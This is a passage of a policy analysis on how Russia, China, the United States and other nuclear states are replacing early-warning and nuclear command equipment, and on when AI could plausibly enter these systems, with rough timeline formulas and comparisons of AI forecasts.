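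Officials announced a successor, EKS, in 1999 and signed the main contract in March 2002. The first of the new satellites, known as Tundra, flew in November 2015, 13 years and eight months after the contract. Russia had lost all its older satellites by February 2015, according to dated headlines in the *Blog archive* of Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, a website run by the researcher Pavel Podvig. It therefore had none for at least nine months.

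The full constellation is supposed to have ten satellites. benborges.xyz (2025), a personal blog and so a weak source, gives 2022 as the target date. Russia launched six between November 2015 and November 2022, about one every 17 months, and no further launch is on record. At that pace, each satellite would have to work for 14 years to keep ten in service. The first two had drifted off their stations by January 2026, when one was ten years old and the other not yet nine. If satellites last ten years at most, resuming launches at the old pace would keep only about seven in service. Nasha Niva reports that the space expert Anatoly Zak blames sanctions and the space industry's money problems.

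Nobody outside Russia is sure how many of the six still work. Russia rarely announces when it retires a satellite, so analysts rely on indirect signs, according to findings by the Swedish defence research agency FOI cited in Militarnyi's *Russia's Space Reconnaissance Capabilities*. In December 2025, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) concluded that only one might be working, because the others had stopped making their usual orbit corrections. Four days later, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) acknowledged that four might be. The old Oko satellites had to hold their orbits precisely, because they looked for missiles against the background of space. Tundra satellites apparently look down at the Earth and can drift more, so a missed correction is weaker evidence of failure. Other observers had also picked up radio signals that looked normal.

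### New radars and short warning

Russia has renewed its radars much faster. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning* lists 15 dedicated warning radars as operational in 2026, including 11 from the Voronezh family, which Russia began to install in the 2000s. Four radars began combat duty in 2014 alone. Replacement was more urgent because the collapse of the Soviet Union had left several radars in other countries. Russia stopped using those in Ukraine in 2008, suspended operations at one in Azerbaijan in 2012, and lost the use of another in Kazakhstan by 2020.

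Even so, it is hard to date a replacement. According to Podvig's headlines, the first Voronezh radar, at Lekhtusi near St Petersburg, entered service in December 2006, was accepted in December 2009 and began combat duty in February 2012. Construction of another, at Olenegorsk near the Norwegian border, had begun by August 2016, and the 2026 list still shows it as under construction. The list also counts both radars at Armavir as operational, although an August post by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) says that Ukrainian drones apparently damaged both in May 2024 and that outsiders do not know whether they are working again.

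Some upgrades change the software but keep the existing equipment. Engineers are also upgrading the software in the radar and command center of Moscow's missile defense system, which Russia accepted for service in 1995. The radar also contributes to early warning. Nothing public suggests that the upgrade includes AI.

Russia could tolerate a gap in its satellite coverage partly because it has never relied on satellites as much as the United States does. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that the Soviet Union had no radars close to American territory, and that satellites would not have given its leaders much more time to decide. Soviet planners considered launching on warning, before any enemy warhead had landed, but chose instead to absorb the first explosions and then retaliate with whatever survived. In the 1980s they began preparing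 to retaliate while an attack was under way, but the procedure still relied on detecting explosions first.

Russia's published doctrine now allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has "reliable data" that missiles are on their way. Podvig doubts that the underlying procedure has changed much, because the geography is the same. If he is right, a bad AI model in a Russian warning center would do less harm than one would expect from the doctrine.

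### What is known about Perimeter

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, is a Soviet system for delivering a launch order after an attack has cut the normal links. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, describes it as heavily automated, but less dramatic than the machine people have long described, which would fire Russia's missiles by itself.

Once warning sensors detect an attack, the leadership can issue a preliminary command that makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but does not itself order a launch. If reserve command posts then lose contact with the leadership and have confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Russian soil, they may give the order themselves. One way to deliver it is Perimeter, which sends special missiles across the country to broadcast the order. Weapons that have survived in their silos then launch without any action by their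 crews. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* notes that an American system also put a transmitter on a rocket.

In September 2026, The Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Russian Dossier Center published an investigation of Object 1335, a reserve command post under a mountain in the Urals. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarizes it. The investigators studied about 2.5 million documents and found purchases of some 20,000 tonnes of steel, with heavy work starting in 2018 and peaking in 2020 and 2021. A Russian colonel wrote that the facility went on combat duty in 2023. Vladimir Putin had hinted at such a project in November 2020, when he told commanders about an "absolutely protected" command post, as quoted by the Ukrainian site Інше ТВ in *Що таке "Мертва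 рука" Путіна. Для чого РФ відновила ядерний проєкт «Периметр»* (2026).

The investigators called this a revival. Podvig objects that Russia never switched the system off. A poster of the unit's history, which the investigators found, shows that construction began in 1982 and has continued ever since. Есина (2026), *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"*, in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, attributes its claim of modernization to the foreign journalists, so it is not independent confirmation.

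| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter can relay a launch order by missile | Soviet and Russian accounts over many years | Strong |
| Russia has expanded Object 1335 | Purchase records, satellite images, officers' articles | Strong |
| Object 1335 can work automatically | A retired general who took part in the upgrade | Fair |
| Russia keeps it in automatic mode | No public evidence | Weak |
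| Russia switched Perimeter back on | Press interpretation, contradicted by the unit's chronology | Very weak |
| Perimeter uses trained models | No public evidence | Very weak |

Kristensen and colleagues report that a regiment at Yurya recently replaced its older Sirena relay missile system with the Sirena-M, which they believe serves as a backup transmitter of launch codes. Perimeter has therefore gone through its own long replacement cycle without a change in function.

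According to The Insider, the system's original designers considered a version in which the relay missiles would launch unless somebody stopped them within a set time. They dropped it because the process might be impossible to stop once it had begun. A separate proposal would have switched the reserve post to automatic operation during a crisis, after telling the enemy. Soviet documents show that this proposal lacked support among the leaders and that the system did not run that way. So fixed rules were enough to automate retaliation in the 1980s, and people's reluctance, rather than old equipment, prevented it.

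Podvig doubts that the automatic mode makes much difference in a reserve post. An officer deep in a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does little that a circuit could not. But people do not always follow such signals automatically. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centers an order to go on combat alert, and the crews at all but one recognized it as a mistake. Those crews were working in peacetime and had working telephones. An officer who had already lost contact with Moscow would have far less information for judging an order, so Podvig's point is stronger for the reserve post than for the rest of the chain.

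He worries more about the earlier steps, where computers help assess the warning and leaders decide whether to issue the preliminary command. This is also where a trained model would be useful, because fixed rules are enough to check the conditions for retaliation but not to interpret an ambiguous radar track.

### China's new warning network

China says little about its nuclear command network. Chris McGuire, the former US official, told ChinaTalk that the Chinese are "rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy". Most public claims about the network come from the Pentagon's annual reports on China's military, and there is no independent check on them as good as Podvig's work on Russia. American forecasts can also be wrong. Kristensen and colleagues note that five years ago Strategic Command predicted a significant increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which has not happened.

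The Pentagon says China has at least three infrared warning satellites and several large radars. In its December 2025 report, it said the satellites could detect an intercontinental missile in 90 seconds, with an alert reaching a command center in three to four minutes. If the missile's flight took 30 minutes, China would have about 26 minutes left to assess the attack, decide how to respond and launch. It would have much less time if the missile came from a nearby submarine. Putin announced in October 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system, but he did not say how much Russia would supply.

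China appears to be moving towards launch on warning, though there is better evidence for the equipment than for the policy. For decades it kept most of its warheads separate from its missiles and planned to retaliate after an attack. Its Academy of Military Science wrote in a 2013 textbook that China could, when conditions allowed, strike back after confirming an enemy launch but before the warheads arrived. In 2021 American researchers found about 300 new missile silos on commercial satellite images. An enemy can target a silo in advance, which gives its owner a reason to fire early. The Pentagon calls the emerging posture "early warning counterstrike". China has not announced a change in policy, and a state could build warning satellites only to move its leaders and mobile missiles to safety.

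Chinese military writing on AI is plentiful but mostly about conventional war. China's 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and some officers have written of a battlefield "singularity", when machines act too fast for people to follow. Outsiders can learn from these essays what officers want or fear, but not what software runs in a warning center. China's 2024 statement with the United States on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons does not cover AI in warning systems.

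### Building a system for the first time

A state without an old warning network avoids much of what slowed the American programmes, such as running two generations of equipment side by side. Its sensors can produce digital data from the start, and its designers can leave room for the processors that a trained model needs. China, for example, has no long line of warning satellites to replace. Saltini and colleagues had this advantage in mind when they wrote that China has no Cold War hardware to retrofit, which is slightly too strong because China built a large missile-tracking radar near Xuanhua in the 1970s.

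A new early-warning system does not yet have a record of mistakes. This was true of the Soviet Union's Oko satellites on the night of 26 September 1983, nine months after they entered service, when a computer reported several missiles coming from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because the satellite's visual picture did not confirm it and he did not expect a real attack to involve only a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that people still questioned its reliability. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

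Podvig thinks the danger of that night is somewhat exaggerated, because senior officers would probably have rejected the alarm, and the most they could have got from the leadership was the preliminary command. The case is still instructive for a country building its first early-warning system. If Oko had run for its first nine months without a false alarm, its operators could have ruled out, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above about four a year (3 ÷ 0.75). After ten years without a false alarm, they could still have ruled out only rates above about one every three years.

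Petrov's doubts kept him from trusting a false alarm, and a trained model with excellent test scores might weaken such doubts. China can get plenty of data on what a rocket looks like from above, since the world sends hundreds of rockets into orbit each year. But it has no more examples of an attack than the United States has, and fewer years of records of false alarms caused by odd reflections and failed circuits. Its engineers could draw on Russian experience, but sensors differ between systems. Even Russia partly started again with Tundra, whose satellites detect missiles differently from Oko's.

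The main concern is a new warning system combined with a policy of acting on it quickly. In 1983 the Soviet Union had an unreliable system but did not plan to launch on its warnings alone. China would lose that margin of safety if it came to rely on launch on warning before learning how its own system fails.

### The other nuclear states

Britain gets much of its missile warning from American satellites and from a radar in Yorkshire that is part of the American network, so its replacement dates depend partly on American ones. France tested two small warning satellites from 2009 but has no operational constellation. Both countries keep submarines at sea that could retaliate later, so they have less need to decide quickly. Kristensen and colleagues report that both have decided to enlarge their arsenals, but this does not show that they are modernizing their command systems at the same pace.

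Missiles could fly between India and Pakistan in well under 15 minutes. Neither country is known to have a constellation of warning satellites, so better sensors would be new equipment rather than replacements. But some flight times are so short that even a perfect warning would leave almost no time to think. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and little reliable public information exists on how it would command them.

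North Korea is another case of automation without AI. A September 2022 law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch the strike. Standing orders seem more likely, and they need no modern equipment.

### Comparing the cases

The table covers the four points on which these countries differ most. "Evidence" grades what outsiders know about the warning and command equipment.

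| State | Age of equipment | Time to build | Warning time | Openness about AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mixed, much of it old | About 11 years for an average large programme | 15 to 30 minutes, less from nearby submarines | Public policy and some projects | Good |
| Russia | New radars, few satellites, upgraded command posts | Almost 14 years to the first new satellite | Shorter than the American, for lack of forward radars | Very low | Fair |
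| China | Mostly new | Unknown, as the start dates are secret | Perhaps 26 minutes after an alert, much less from nearby submarines | One joint statement, many military essays | Weak |
| Britain and France | Britain shares American sensors | Partly depends on the United States for Britain | Shorter from Russia, with less need to use it | Public pledges | Fair |
| India and Pakistan | Little public information | Unknown | Minutes | General statements | Weak |
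| Israel | Little public information | Unknown | Minutes from regional launches | Very low on nuclear use | Very weak |
| North Korea | Little public information | Unknown | Minutes | Very low | Very weak |

Ranking nuclear states by the age of their equipment alone would misjudge where AI could do the most harm, because it ignores how long leaders have to respond to a warning. Russia's radars are newer than commonly assumed, but its leaders have little time. Britain depends partly on old American equipment but can wait before responding.

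### Whether the fastest or the slowest state matters more

The added danger from AI begins when the first nuclear state adopts it, however slowly the others modernize. If each of the nine nuclear states had a 0.01 percent chance per year of launching by mistake, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 0.09 percent. If one state then adopted a bad AI warning system that raised its own chance to 0.5 percent, the total would rise to about 0.58 percent, more than six times as high, even though the other eight had changed nothing. These figures are invented, but the total rises sharply whenever one state's risk rises far above the others'.

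States that modernize slowly matter more for added safety. If AI then halved the risk in the other eight states, the total risk would fall only from 0.58 to 0.54 percent. Better warning in the United States is useful to everyone, but it can't stop a mistaken launch by another country.

The fastest state, for this purpose, is the first to let AI shape its judgement of an attack while also planning to respond within minutes. A state could be first to use AI in maintenance or translation without adding much risk, and a state that plans to absorb an attack before responding can survive a false alarm from its own software. China could meet both conditions before the United States finishes replacing its aircraft, though no public evidence shows that it intends to. The United States could also be first, by adding software to ground computers it already has.

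Other governments might not notice a new AI model on a ground computer, because it would leave no trace like a satellite's orbit or the steel going into a mountain. Analysts can follow the orbit and count the steel, and they still disagree about whether Russia's satellites work.

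## When AI could change nuclear risk, route by route

AI could reach different parts of nuclear command at different times. An analysis tool on an office network could be in use in 2027, but a function that needs a newly designed aircraft would probably have to wait until the late 2030s. Outside NC3, AI has already sped up conventional targeting. The argument that slow equipment replacement limits AI applies the longest of these delays to every use. Old equipment also limits AI only if AI improves quickly. If very capable AI doesn't arrive until 2050, most of the new equipment should already be in service.

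### A separate date for each use

The earliest date for a use of AI inside NC3 is roughly:

earliest date = date of requirement + development + certification + fielding

The date of requirement is when someone with a budget decides to get the system. Development ends when the system passes its developers' tests. Certification here means whatever approval the job needs, which may be a full nuclear review or only a security check for an office tool. Fielding ends when the first units are using the system.

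The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. Programmes can save time by overlapping them, but more often they lose time to delays. If a use of AI depends on a second programme, the later of the two dates applies. For example, software that processes data from the new polar warning satellites can't be used before about 2030, even if it is finished earlier.

The table works through three examples. The durations are illustrations, not forecasts, and all three start from a requirement in January 2027.

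| Step | Analysis tool on an existing classified network | New software for warning data | Function that needs a new aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 3–12 months | 12–36 months | 84–108 months |
| Certification | 1–6 months | 6–24 months | 12–24 months |
| Fielding | 1–6 months | 3–12 months | 24–36 months |
| Total | 5–24 months | 21–72 months | 120–168 months |
| Earliest date | June 2027 to January 2029 | October 2028 to January 2033 | January 2037 to January 2041 |

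The analysis tool would summarize intelligence reports for Strategic Command. The example assumes that a good enough model already exists, that the network has computers to run it, and that only security officials have to approve it. Project Maven suggests that the short end of the range is realistic. Hays cites a Pentagon announcement in July 2017 that Maven, which began that year, would have algorithms in a war zone by the end of the year. The tool would also need access to the reports, and getting that could take longer than getting the software. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Admiral Correll complained in August 2026 that agencies and commands often keep intelligence data to themselves.

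The durations for warning software come mainly from FORGE, the new ground system for the warning satellites. The company SciTec went through a 12-month prototype competition and won a production agreement in August 2022 (Edwards, 2025, *SciTec’s FORGE Missile Warning System Achieves Space Force Operational Acceptance*). The Space Force accepted the resulting software for operations on 23 September 2025, about four years after the competition began (Oxford, 2025, *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*). The Space Force must have wanted the software before the competition began.

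FORGE is also the clearest public sign that American missile warning already uses AI. A SciTec executive told Edwards's publication that the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack", and that this makes the system more sensitive and lets it detect stealthier threats sooner. This is a contractor's description of its own product, and it doesn't explain what the trained models are used to decide. Higher sensitivity can also cause more false alarms.

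The software may not yet feed Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, the network that combines sensor data and on which a president would rely. In Breaking Defense's *Next-Gen OPIR 2 steps forward 1 step back for missile warning effort* (2024), an official said that the Space Force would extend FORGE to this network in 2026. She also expected a delivery from SciTec by the end of 2024, but SciTec completed it in September 2025, nine months late. If the extension slipped by as much, it would come by September 2027. So for this use of AI, most of the time in the formula has already passed.

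The third example is an AI that chooses among an aircraft's radio links when an enemy jams some of them. It assumes an aircraft at the same stage as Looking Glass-Next, the planned flying command post. Gebara (2026), in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, told Congress in April that the Air Force had received this mission in November 2025 and was still working out the requirements. The E-130J, which will relay orders to submarines, is a useful comparison because its development began in December 2024. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy’s New ‘Doomsday Plane’ Delayed*, reports that the Navy now expects to decide on production in April 2029, more than four years after development began. The upper end of the range may prove too low. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that the average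 time to deliver a major weapon rose again this year, despite repeated promises to speed up.

### Forecasts that disagree about AI

These dates assume that today's AI is good enough for the job. This is plausible for summarizing reports, but tasks like judging an adversary's intentions may need much better AI, and forecasters disagree widely about when that will exist.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, expects its main milestone, the Automated Coder, to arrive soon. This is an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, the group reported that its forecasts had become slightly shorter again. It also found that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent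 of the pace in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario. At 75 percent of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

One of the group's methods is simple enough to check by hand. It measures how many times faster programmers work with AI, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles programmers' speed today, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of 20 times. The wait is then:

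5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That wait, counted from August 2026, would end in May 2028. A present speedup of only 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, would lengthen it to about 44 months, or until April 2030. The forecast is more sensitive to the doubling time. If the remainder doubled once a year, the wait would be 51 months even with Kokotajlo's estimate of today's speedup. Another member of the group gives the Automated Coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035.

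The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is much more cautious. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a very strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying the experts' 80 and 25 percent figures gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, although combining medians this way is only approximate.

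Part of the gap exists because the forecasters were answering different questions. An AI could replace programmers years before it could replace lawyers and accountants. The AI Futures Project also forecasts what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates do not allow for governments or companies slowing it down. The panel's median answers already look too slow in the short term. The panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. That is only weak evidence about 2050, since the panel could be wrong about software and right about the rest of the economy. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of several kinds of forecast, found that every group had shortened its estimates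 in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

Even the cautious panel expects large changes before the current round of replacements is complete. On average, its experts gave a 70 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity did. Neither group was asked about nuclear weapons.

### If AI advances quickly or slowly

The table combines the forecasts with the formula for a job that needs much better AI than today's and that engineers can start only when that AI exists. It uses July 2028 for fast progress, roughly the date of Kokotajlo's Automated Coder, and January 2050 for slow progress, the panel's median year for AGI. These dates are also illustrative, because neither milestone guarantees that an AI could do a nuclear job. The last row assumes that the new aircraft has room for computers that engineers can add later.

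| Use | Today's AI is enough | Better AI in July 2028 | Better AI in January 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis tool | June 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to July 2030 | June 2050 to January 2052 |
| Warning software | October 2028 to January 2033 | April 2030 to July 2034 | October 2051 to January 2056 |
| Function on a new aircraft | January 2037 to January 2041 | January 2037 to January 2041 | October 2051 to January 2056 |

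If AI advances quickly, that function will still have to wait for the aircraft, so the argument from slow replacement holds for it. But analysts and advisers would have the same AI six to twelve years earlier. A command might then have very capable software in its offices and 1980s radios in its aircraft. Officers would be tempted to get around the old equipment by copying its data to a separate computer, which could bring AI into attack assessment without anyone having planned it.

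If AI advances slowly, the new aircraft will be flying long before the better AI exists, so engineers could add the AI as software without waiting for new equipment. Certifiers would also have more time to develop tests, but they might still lack enough evidence. At the rate of suspicious events in 1979 and 1980, the warning network would record about 2,250 of them between 2027 and 2050, fewer than the 3,000 needed to confirm a false-alarm rate below one in 1,000.

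Slow replacement of nuclear command systems is therefore a weak reason for confidence, whether AI develops quickly or slowly. If AI develops slowly, the reassurance comes from that slow development, not from old equipment such as floppy disks and aircraft.

### Design choices that will last

Engineers are now settling designs that may outlast several generations of AI. Correll told a symposium in August 2026 that current decisions about requirements, timelines and resources would serve the country "for the next 50 to 70 years" (Salem 2026, *STRATCOM*), or until sometime between 2076 and 2096. Hays thinks the new systems will probably operate in an era of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, even if they serve for less time than the old ones. He calls current NC3 architectures "wholly unprepared" for this and wants planners to start working through scenarios immediately.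 His prediction is speculative, but planners would be imprudent to assume the opposite about equipment meant to last into the 2070s.

The capacity of a data link is one such choice. If an aircraft's link carried 1,200 bits a second, a thousand-word summary from a model on the ground would arrive in about 40 seconds. A one-megabyte satellite image would take almost two hours, so a model on board could not use fresh images. Replacing the aircraft's computers every few years would not solve this problem.

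The choice of airframe may also limit the use of AI. The Navy chose the E-130J's airframe four years before development began, according to TWZ's *Choice Of C-130 For New Navy ‘Doomsday Plane’ Questioned In Watchdog Report*, and the mission equipment must now be made lighter to fit. With so little weight to spare, the aircraft may have little room for large AI processors. The Navy's budget papers for fiscal year 2027, which TWZ quotes, list power generation, cooling and hardening against electromagnetic pulse among the work still under way.

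FORGE is easier to change. Space Systems Command, the part of the Space Force that buys its equipment, describes FORGE as a government-owned system with a modular open design that can run commercial and open-source software. FORGE can therefore add new AI models from different companies without a new ground system. This is useful if the models are good, but it also lets AI spread through routine software updates.

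Satellites that the Space Force buys in batches fall somewhere between the two, because designers can make changes with each new batch. New batches may come later than planned, because GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) found that the Pentagon overestimates how ready some critical parts are, including the spacecraft.

Designers can also keep AI out on purpose. They can install a one-way link, hardware that lets data leave the warning network but lets nothing back in. A model on the other side could read the data and advise officers but could not alter a warning. This limit would hold until somebody replaced the link, even if a later government dropped the policy behind it. Designers could also leave no electronic path from a planning computer to the equipment that sends orders, so a person would always have to enter the order by hand.

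Recording data is useful whether or not AI is ever used. If the new warning systems store every suspicious event in a consistent format, including the raw sensor data, engineers can use those records to test any later software. If the systems keep only the officers' conclusions, no later upgrade can recover the missing data.

The next 15 months or so matter more than usual for these choices. The Navy expects to hold the E-130J's critical design review at the end of 2027, and changes become much more expensive after that. TWZ's *Navy doomsday plane fleet to almost double in size with new E-130Js* reports that the first test aircraft passed through an earlier review in spring 2026, so some of the design is already firm. Sentinel's launch control center is still in design, and the Air Force has not yet settled the requirements for Looking Glass-Next. The E-4C is further along. Its contractor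 already owns the aircraft it will convert and, Gebara told Congress, began several years of flight and ground tests in August 2025.

The main reason to leave room for AI is that waiting for the next generation could take 50 years. The main risk is that spare capacity makes it easy to add AI under pressure, before anyone has tested it properly. A reasonable compromise would be to leave room where AI only reads data and informs people, and to build physical barriers where it could alter warnings or send orders.

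### Benefits that also have to wait

Slow modernization, often described as a safety margin, also delays improvements. If AI could filter warning data as well as Hays hopes and combine data from allies faster, officers would face fewer false alarms and leaders would have more time to decide.

The cost of waiting can be estimated in the same rough way as the dates. Suppose that the present network produces one serious false alarm every ten years and better software would halve that rate. A ten-year delay would then cost:

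(0.10 − 0.05) × 10 = 0.5 serious false alarms

Most false alarms do not lead to war, so the added risk of war would be far smaller. These figures are invented, and the delay could instead lower the risk. If the new software doubled the rate of false alarms, the same delay would prevent one false alarm.

The benefit of extra time depends on how leaders use it. If software confirmed an attack one minute sooner, a president with six minutes to decide would have seven. But a military staff could also use the extra minute to prepare a faster launch. Hays argues that modernization should put resilience before speed for this reason. Intelligence might offer more time than faster processing of missile tracks. Correll said that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would notice them. A warning three days before a crisis gives leaders far more time than an extra minute during one,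 but if it were wrong, it could alarm them three days too early.

Old equipment and certification also tend to delay the better-tested uses of AI most. Software that filters warning data has to pass reviews that may not apply to an adviser's language model, so leaders could get untested advice years before they get better-tested warnings. A government that wanted AI to reduce nuclear risk would probably approve tested warning software more quickly than AI for crisis advice.

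### Whether ordinary risk reduction keeps its value

Some people argue that if slow replacement keeps AI from changing NC3 for many years, the ordinary ways of reducing nuclear risk will also stay useful for many years. These include direct lines between leaders, advance notice of missile tests, limits on weapons, forces that can survive an attack, and plans that do not require a quick launch.

The conclusion is sound, but slow equipment is a poor reason for it. AI can raise nuclear risk from outside NC3 or through a separate computer, so old equipment does not keep an agreement from becoming outdated. A better reason is that many ordinary measures work quickly and help whether or not AI is involved. For example, a leader who can wait out a doubtful warning is safer whether the warning comes from a faulty chip, a forged video or a bad AI model.

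Suppose a measure lowers the annual chance of nuclear war from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. If AI makes it useless after two years, it prevents about 0.4 percentage points of risk. If it lasts twelve years, it prevents about 2.4 points, which makes it six times as valuable. An inexpensive measure may still be worth adopting even if it lasts only two years.

Speed therefore matters when choosing among ordinary measures. In June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their first direct line, and it was working by the end of August. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, entered into force in February 2011, less than two years after negotiations began. Both took much less time than a new command aircraft takes. Gebara notes that the treaty's expiry in February 2026 left the two countries without any formal nuclear arms control agreement for the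 first time in over 50 years. A replacement would be politically difficult, but it would not have to wait for any NC3 programme to finish.

This reasoning could fail if very capable AI changes politics, procurement or the military balance before the new equipment arrives. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI companies could automate their own programming within two years, and much stronger systems might follow. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage might threaten war to prevent it. New weapons or sensors could make today's forces easier to destroy, and AI could shorten the purchasing process that all these dates depend on.

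The effect on procurement is the easiest of these to test. Suppose an aircraft programme began in July 2028 and AI halved the 84 months of development in the example, but certification and fielding still took 36 months. The aircraft would enter use in January 2035, only two years earlier than one begun in January 2027 at the present pace. To save much more time, AI would have to speed up factories, flight tests and safety reviews as well as programming. That could happen eventually.

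The military balance would also change slowly where it depends on building sensors, submarines or interceptors. Political reactions are the more serious problem, because a leader can act on a forecast before anyone has built anything. Ordinary measures such as hotlines between governments and survivable forces would be especially useful then. Hotlines help a government explain what its AI programme is for, and a government whose forces can survive an attack has less reason to strike first out of fear.

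Some ordinary measures would still lose value. A limit on the number of missile launchers would offer less reassurance if AI let one side find most of the other's launchers, because equal numbers would no longer mean equal chances of survival. Governments that take the possibility of fast AI progress seriously should therefore favour measures that work within a year or two and do not depend on hiding forces. Giving leaders more time to decide meets both conditions. A president could order planners to stop relying on launch under attack without buying new communications equipment, though the forces would have to survive an attack while leaders decided.
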